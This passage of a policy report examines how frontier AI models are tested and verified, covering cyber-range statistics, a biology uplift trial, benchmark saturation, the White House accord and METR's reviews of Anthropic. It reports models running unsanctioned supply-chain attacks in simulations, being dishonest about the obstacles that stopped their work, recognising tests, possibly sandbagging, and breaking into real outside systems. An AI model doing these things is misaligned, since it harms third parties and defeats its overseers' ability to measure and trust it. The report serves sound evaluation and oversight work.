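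The two versions of Mythos Preview have overlapping intervals on The Last Ones. If both had a true success rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between their results about a quarter of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence that the newer version had improved, although its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence.

Failures are even easier to misread. If a model has a true success rate of p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

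p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at a one-sided 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker making five attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, which is cheap for a decision about releasing a frontier model.

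These intervals cover only chance variation between repeated attempts on the same network, so more runs can't show how a model would do on other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy network 12 times, but a different company's network might have stopped it every time. Testers who want to generalise need more networks, which are slow to build.

### Biology: can a novice do it?

A government can let a model attack a simulated network, but nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so testers use substitutes. The cheapest are written questions, which show whether a model can answer correctly but not whether a person could use the answers in a laboratory. A controlled trial comes closer to measuring this by giving some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do. Researchers call the difference in performance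 "uplift".

The best public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone while doing laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

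Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few completions, a rough 95% interval for the effect ranges from an almost 80% drop in the completion rate to nearly triple the rate. The trial therefore shows no sign of a large benefit on the main measure, but it can't rule one out. A modest benefit seems more plausible than none. The group with AI models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

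The trial shows much less about today's models, because participants used models from summer 2025, several generations ago. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) already treats the model as reaching the company's lower biology threshold, which concerns non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Trials like this take months to run and analyse, so developers have usually replaced the models before the results appear. The trial is still a warning about relying on written tests, because models already did well on written biology questions in 2025 and that didn't give participants a clear advantage in the lab.

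Novices doing lab work are also only one route to harm. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from published papers. If agents can do this, restricting who may download the tools offers less protection. Trained scientists, whom the novice trial did not cover, would be most likely to benefit.

### Misalignment has no agreed unit

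Cyber testers can count compromised networks, and biology testers can count completed laboratory tasks. Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer or user didn't intend, has no comparable measure. Most tests place a model in an invented situation and count how often it misbehaves, but the percentage depends heavily on the situation. A tester could get 1% or 50% from the same model by changing how easy it is to misbehave and how much the model gains from doing so.

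In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test of "blocker deception", which measures whether a model is honest about the obstacles that stopped its work. Both are worth measuring, but nobody knows how many hidden obstacles are as bad as one supply-chain attack. Comparing two models on the same test can still be useful, but there is no way to combine the tests into a level of danger or to say which level is too high.

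Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would misbehave in 3,000 of them. An invented test may also leave out the situations in which the model would misbehave.

Without a unit for risk, assessors tend to judge it by capability. METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That argument gets weaker every time a model beats a test like Zero Energy.

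### Would two companies classify the same model alike?

The top "Critical" level in OpenAI's cyber policy has two alternative definitions. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. UK AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. Those results fit the second definition well.

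The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Comparing Zero Energy with each threshold shows how much the result depends on the threshold's wording.

| Developer | Cyber threshold, in brief | Does Zero Energy show that a model meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Yes, if Zero Energy counts as hardened |
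| Microsoft, "Critical" | Enables well-resourced experts to carry out new, effective attacks on hardened targets, or helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws | Probably, on the same condition |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Takes over a company-sized network with best-practice protection, automatically | Doubtful, since the network was small and lacked some protections |
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws, beyond what public tools allow | No, since no human attacker took part |
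| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Unclear, since the models took control but destroyed nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No, since the test didn't estimate harm |

Each company would also have its own tests, so the table isn't a prediction of their decisions. But on this evidence alone, OpenAI could reasonably put GPT-6.2 Astra in its top category, and Meta could reasonably decide that its own threshold hadn't been reached.

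Biology thresholds look more alike. Anthropic's lower threshold covers non-novel weapons and its higher one covers novel weapons, roughly the distinction OpenAI draws between High and Critical. The two companies would probably rank a set of models in the same order, but they might set their thresholds at different levels. One reason is the baseline for measuring how much a model helps, which for OpenAI is the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing some procedure with 2021 tools, 28% with free models available today and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but only 2 over current public tools, which is the baseline Amazon uses for cyberattacks.

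Companies may also require different levels of proof. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and began taking precautions. Another developer could adopt the same threshold but wait for proof that its model had crossed it. The two would then treat the same uncertain result in opposite ways, and most results near a threshold are uncertain when samples are small.

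Developers can respond differently even when their models receive the same classification. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access to its cyber abilities. In April, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, although the strongest network the model had compromised by then was small and weakly defended.

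### Getting the best out of a model

A test can't show an ability that the testers fail to draw out. "Elicitation" means getting a model to perform at its best by improving its prompts, tools and harness, the software that runs it through a long task. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that testers should measure the whole system of model, harness and tools. Booz Allen sells cyber security services and benefits when clients are worried, but a harness that changes a ranking this much is a problem for anyone who sets thresholds by model.

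If testers keep adjusting the prompts until a model does well on a particular set of tasks, it may get a score that it couldn't match on new ones. Elicitation also makes models harder to compare, because giving them all the same prompt may favour the one it happens to suit. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, suggests that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model when they want to know what it can do at its best. It adds that they should record each change and its effect on the score.

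### Scores that depend on the budget

Models work on long tasks by producing text, which testers measure in tokens, or pieces of words. A model with more tokens can try more approaches. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its result of 3 in 10 partly depends on that limit.

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is advancing. UK AISI tracks a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the earlier rate, the time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the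 later rate almost sixfold. UK AISI warns that time horizons predict performance inexactly, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly.

The token limit may make even the faster estimate too low. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it about 3% of the way through. UK AISI has since found that raising the limits changes the abilities it measures, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

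A framework should state the test budget next to its threshold and explain whose budget it represents, because a test run on a petty criminal's budget shows little about what a hostile state could do with the same model.

### Models that notice the test

A test of behaviour is only useful if the model behaves as it would elsewhere. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment and taking steps to hide its location from the agent. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Newer models may be even better at recognising tests. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

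A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most in tests of misalignment. A cyber test openly asks the model to do its best, so recognising the test may not change much. But if a model that would lie to a customer recognises an honesty test and tells the truth, its good score is not evidence of honesty. Capability tests become vulnerable too if a model has a reason to "sandbag", or hide what it can do. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it, and repeating the test won't help to show which.

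### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The Decoder reported that about a year later, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on them and 99% on tasks one level below. That second score is so close to the maximum that the lower-level tasks can no longer measure improvement.

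OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. Part of the gap may come from test answers that had leaked into the model's training data, and the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. In either case, the 100% score alone gives a poor idea of how the model handles new flaws.

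Saturated tests can also hide large differences between models. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. But on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A small advantage on each step can add up over a long attack. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 94% of the time and one error ends the attempt, it finishes less than 5% of the time.

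Building harder tests takes longer than beating them. Zero Energy, a cyber range, took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," in a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A framework that names a particular test can therefore become useless within months. A framework that describes an ability in general terms lasts longer, but it has the same wording problems that make companies' thresholds hard to compare.

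### What the institutes agreed on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has produced the closest thing to shared government rules for testing. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it published eight areas of agreement, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

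Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and match their elicitation to that purpose. They should check for errors, for instance by reading transcripts of the model's actions, which might reveal cheating. Reports should describe each test separately, explain the methods well enough for others to repeat them and put the main findings in plain language. Evaluators should also give uncertainty estimates, make tests realistic and consider different languages and cultures.

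Few people would object to these principles, but following them is harder. In its own post on Mythos Preview, UK AISI reported 3 completions in 10 attempts without giving an uncertainty interval, and outsiders can't repeat the classified US benchmark.

The members left five questions open:

- whether evaluators should always start from a model of how an ability could lead to harm
- what to test first when time and money are short
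- how much to publish
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them

Some members have since offered answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for sharing enough for readers to understand and trust the results. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would still withhold details that could help attackers or spoil the test. France's institute recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform, and running cheap tests first to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that tests of a system should reflect where and how people use it. These institutes' views don't bind the other members.

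In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which is more practical. It covers choosing tests, eliciting abilities, running the tests and finding errors, and it tells evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgement. But it applies mainly to existing automated question-and-answer tests. It leaves out tests of agents such as Zero Energy, uplift studies such as the novice trial, tests of how models tend to behave, and tests of safeguards. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will next work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

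## Who checks the measurements

A developer that tests its own model can make an honest mistake, or describe a borderline result as a pass, and outsiders usually won't find out. Frameworks therefore need a verifier, which until recently was nearly always another department of the same company. Government institutes, intelligence agencies, non-profits and hired auditors now do some of this checking, but each lacks something a good verifier needs.

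### What a verifier needs

The value of a check depends on the verifier's expertise, independence, access to the model and the company's records, and power to act on a bad finding. The table compares five possible verifiers. One, the federally funded research centre, is a non-profit laboratory that works for a government sponsor. It has only been proposed for this role so far.

| Verifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
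|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (CAISI, UK AISI) | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Experienced testers who know about secret threats | Takes no side commercially, but answers to politicians | Can advise, and sometimes publish |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Near-final models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Very strong in hacking | Wants the models for its own work | Decides which models count as covered |
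| Auditor hired by the developer | Whatever the contract allows, which can be a lot | Varies widely | The developer chooses and pays it | Can refuse to sign off |
| Independent non-profit (METR) | Very deep at Anthropic since October 2026 | Strong in evaluating AI agents, but few staff | Should hold no shares in the developer, but has social ties to the industry | Can publish, within agreed limits |
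| Federally funded research centre | None yet | Cleared staff and secure laboratories | Takes no money from developers, but depends on its sponsor | Would only advise |

Evaluators find it hard to get deep access and stay independent. Developers give the deepest access to people they trust, and can withdraw it if the arrangement is voluntary. Public funding removes the commercial pressure but adds political pressure, as CAISI found when it was told to stop publishing its evaluations.

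Power is the scarcest of the four. None of these verifiers can order a developer to do anything, whereas the US road safety agency can order a carmaker to recall its cars. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June, but it used export controls and didn't publish a finding from any verifier to justify them.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page document called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety policies, did not sign.

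The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists. The document had no dates. According to Stan, the companies agreed on dates in early December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the White House published them on X.

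| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
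| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

There is no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired that early could help write good standards, but would then be auditing its own advice. The standards are internal to each company, so two companies could both pass while meeting quite different ones. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which might reduce these differences.

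The best argument for the accord is that it puts outsiders inside the companies now, when Congress has passed nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier set of legislative ideas had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology, according to Duball. Boards also know how to run the four layers, which resemble the way listed companies already check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a committee of independent directors. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the document acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) treats the accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

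Critics reply that the companies still make all the decisions while other people bear much of the risk. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. This argument gained some support that week, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the report is right, staff had noticed the danger but nobody could make the company act. The accord gives that job to the board committee, whose members owe their duties to the company.

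Outsiders have examined AI companies' models, and the best-documented example is METR's work at Anthropic. But Trump defended self-policing partly by saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 risk report covers its models from February to July. The company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. METR published its assessment of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any part of the review,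 but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The reviewed section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight linked claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that the company would probably contain most of the harm from any misalignment that exists.

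METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods in it would detect a higher risk.

Agreeing with a conclusion for different reasons may look like a technicality, but it matters a lot for the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe needs three things:

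risk = chance the model is capable of it × chance it is misaligned × chance the safeguards fail

The company estimates these three probabilities at 1%, 5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.01%. A reviewer accepts the 1% but finds the evidence for the other two weak and uses 50% and 80% instead, which gives 0.4%. That is much higher but still under 1%. The next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough. With the other two estimates unchanged, the company's result rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 20%. The company and the reviewer agreed that the old model was fairly safe, but they now disagree about whether anyone should run the new one.

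METR (2026) had reached the same kind of verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that models could substantially speed up AI research well before they fully automated it.

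METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had come to light since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This reasoning is sensible, but people deciding whether to release a model can't use evidence that emerges only after its release.

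These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. Both the May review and an earlier one by METR (2026), on the risk of sabotage by the same model, came in two versions, because Anthropic sent METR a revised text and METR expected the public report to match it. METR can therefore get a company to correct its argument, but not to hold back a model.

### What the public did not see

Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions, and METR read the unredacted version. Examples found only in that version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, readers could not have known that the published text gave too favourable an impression. They still can't judge how large the difference is, because the examples remain private.

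METR's access improved sharply in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

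METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding is more pointed than any in the October review, and METR reached it by comparing the private report with a large amount of other internal data.

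The public could see less of the basis for it, however. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether a finding depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR saw far more in November than the little it had seen in October, but it could no longer publish everything it wrote, so readers had to take much more on trust.

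*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how public and private versions can differ without either being false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private report, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet 2" is accurate for 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

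Anthropic said the November redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That could be a real safety reason, since faster rivals would make the race worse, but a company would also want to hide such information for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains any given redaction. Anthropic could show the full text to a body with a public duty, such as a government institute, which could confirm that the cuts hadn't made the published version misleading.

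Deep access can also help before the verifier has found anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The prospect of outside review seems to have led the company to check its own records more thoroughly.

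Every verifier with deep access gives attackers another place to steal secrets from. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for models that were already public. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer that refuses access on security grounds may therefore have a legitimate concern.

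### Is METR independent enough?

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly misleading. In Gyges's view, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

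Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor represents a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR works at the developer's invitation. The point about social ties is harder to weigh. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review a 186-page risk argument, and most of them have worked or lived near the people who build the models. A strict rule against such ties would exclude some of the best reviewers, at least until other institutions have trained replacements.

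METR's record is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced it. It has twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and it doesn't depend on a single company for its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Still, in its May, October and November reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed with the company about the level of risk. Nobody yet knows whether METR would keep its access if it thought a model was too dangerous and Anthropic disagreed.

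### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A for-profit auditor has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the company it audits is also its customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

In the state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help in 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed several things at once:

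- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A second team re-measured a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air. The second team's measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly in the plants where the new rules applied, so a difference in who the new system attracted can't explain the result. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

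The trial is strong evidence that choosing and paying your own auditor can corrupt the result. It can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants in the new system got them all at once. It also depended on two conditions that AI auditing mostly lacks. First, anyone with the right instrument could re-measure a chimney's emissions and get a true value, which isn't possible for "the risk from misalignment". Second, the regulator could punish plants that broke the limit, so they had a reason to cut pollution once auditors reported it accurately.

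Re-measurement could still work for the parts of an AI audit that produce hard numbers, such as how often a model completed a simulated attack. If an auditor falsified 20 results and a second team re-ran a random tenth of all the results, the team would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one false result. With that chance of being caught, even a fairly small penalty would deter the auditor.

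OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment to outside assessors depend on their results. That rules out the most direct pressure, but assessors may still want to keep the client. Gujarat's plants didn't need to tie the fee to a particular reading, because an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client. Auditors under the White House accord could face the same pressure, since one hired in December 2026 will presumably want to be hired again in 2027.

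### Grading the audits

In the accord, "auditor" could mean anyone from a consultant who reads the company's policies to a team with full access to its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which kind of audit took place. A higher level means the auditor accepted less without checking it.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. No one in the industry was doing better than this when the paper appeared in January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation, including those from models that only employees use. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1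 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

By this standard, METR's October review, which used only Anthropic's own report, was probably no higher than AAL-1, and its November work came closer to AAL-2. A label like this would have made the difference clear to readers who knew only that METR had "reviewed" Anthropic twice. It would also have tightened the requirements behind the December deadlines, which a company can currently meet by hiring almost anyone.

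The levels grade the audit, not the model, which could cause confusion. An AAL-2 audit that found serious problems is worse news than an AAL-1 audit that found none, though a company's advertising might imply the opposite. Conclusions about a model can also become misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An annual audit, like those accountants do, would miss most of the important changes.

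To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships with developers, that contracts use standard terms so companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke a firm's accreditation. The model is the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR. They have an interest in the market growing, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong, and a strict accreditor would also make work harder for some of them.

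### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh go further in addressing the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and pay for the work with fees collected from developers. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a developer could not replace one for writing a harsh report.

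This matches the Gujarat reform on who picks the auditor and who pays. It would still need something like re-measuring a random sample of results, since an auditor can be lazy as well as biased. The main weakness is that the fee scheme is opt-in. A developer with something to hide could stay out or leave after a bad audit, which would partly restore the old incentive. Government contracts might persuade companies to stay, and Brundage and colleagues suggest writing audit requirements into public procurement.

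Neutral assignment works best with a large pool of interchangeable auditors, but few organisations could handle the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. Each change of auditor would also expose a developer's secrets to another team. For the next few years, a clearinghouse might have to choose among a handful of firms, appoint them for long terms, and bar developers from ending those appointments early.

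Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer supervised private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to the same political influence. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could pressure whoever assigned the auditors.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

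The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both sets the classified cyber benchmark and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to separate the two jobs by appointing federally funded research centres as assessors. It has named four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when independent assessors check cloud services for government use.

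This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, because it needs no new institution and lets an outsider check a secret benchmark without making it public. But the extra step would take time, and the government's early access lasts at most 30 days.

The proposed assessors would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A laboratory would find it awkward to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is wrong. A centre with a different sponsor, such as the Energy Department, would be a better choice to check the benchmark.

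Developers combine the roles even more completely. Anthropic writes its thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges whether a model has crossed them. Its August report lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, since the first version is often badly worded, but a company that can change its thresholds while its models approach them needs someone else to approve the changes. The White House accord does not change this arrangement, because the outside auditor's task is to assess whether the company's own controls work.

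### Is there anything to audit yet?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks much of this discussion is premature. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that, at least on losing control of AI, companies don't yet make structured, standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Misalignment has no agreed measure, and when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training just taught it to pass. Accountants can check a company's profits because they agree on what profit is, but an AI auditor who reports that the risk is "low" is giving a personal judgement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't learn from that judgement or correct it. Cotra would rather see the evidence published, so that the field can work out what the standards should be.

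METR's experience largely supports Cotra's view. Its most useful findings concerned specific defects, such as a miscounted survey answer or a speed-up of 1.97 that was published only as less than 2. Both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence behind the overall judgement. Auditors hired this winter could reasonably start with questions that have a right answer: whether a test ran with the safeguards off, how many transcripts the company searched for incidents, whether anyone tampered with the monitoring, and whether the published report matches the private one.

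## What made earlier provisional standards last

The standards that AI companies and their new auditors agree on this winter will help only as long as people use them. Most frontier AI frameworks are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. But other industries have also written safety and measurement standards in a hurry after a scare, and some of those are still in use decades later.

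Three theories from political science and economics help explain why earlier provisional standards lasted. They concern how arrangements become harder to leave over time, how much bargaining power the parties who write them have, and how regulators tend to end up serving the companies they oversee. Each implies something different about a framework written in a crisis.

### Why early choices stick

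In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that many institutions persist because of "increasing returns". The more people use an arrangement, the more each gains by staying with it and the harder it becomes to switch.

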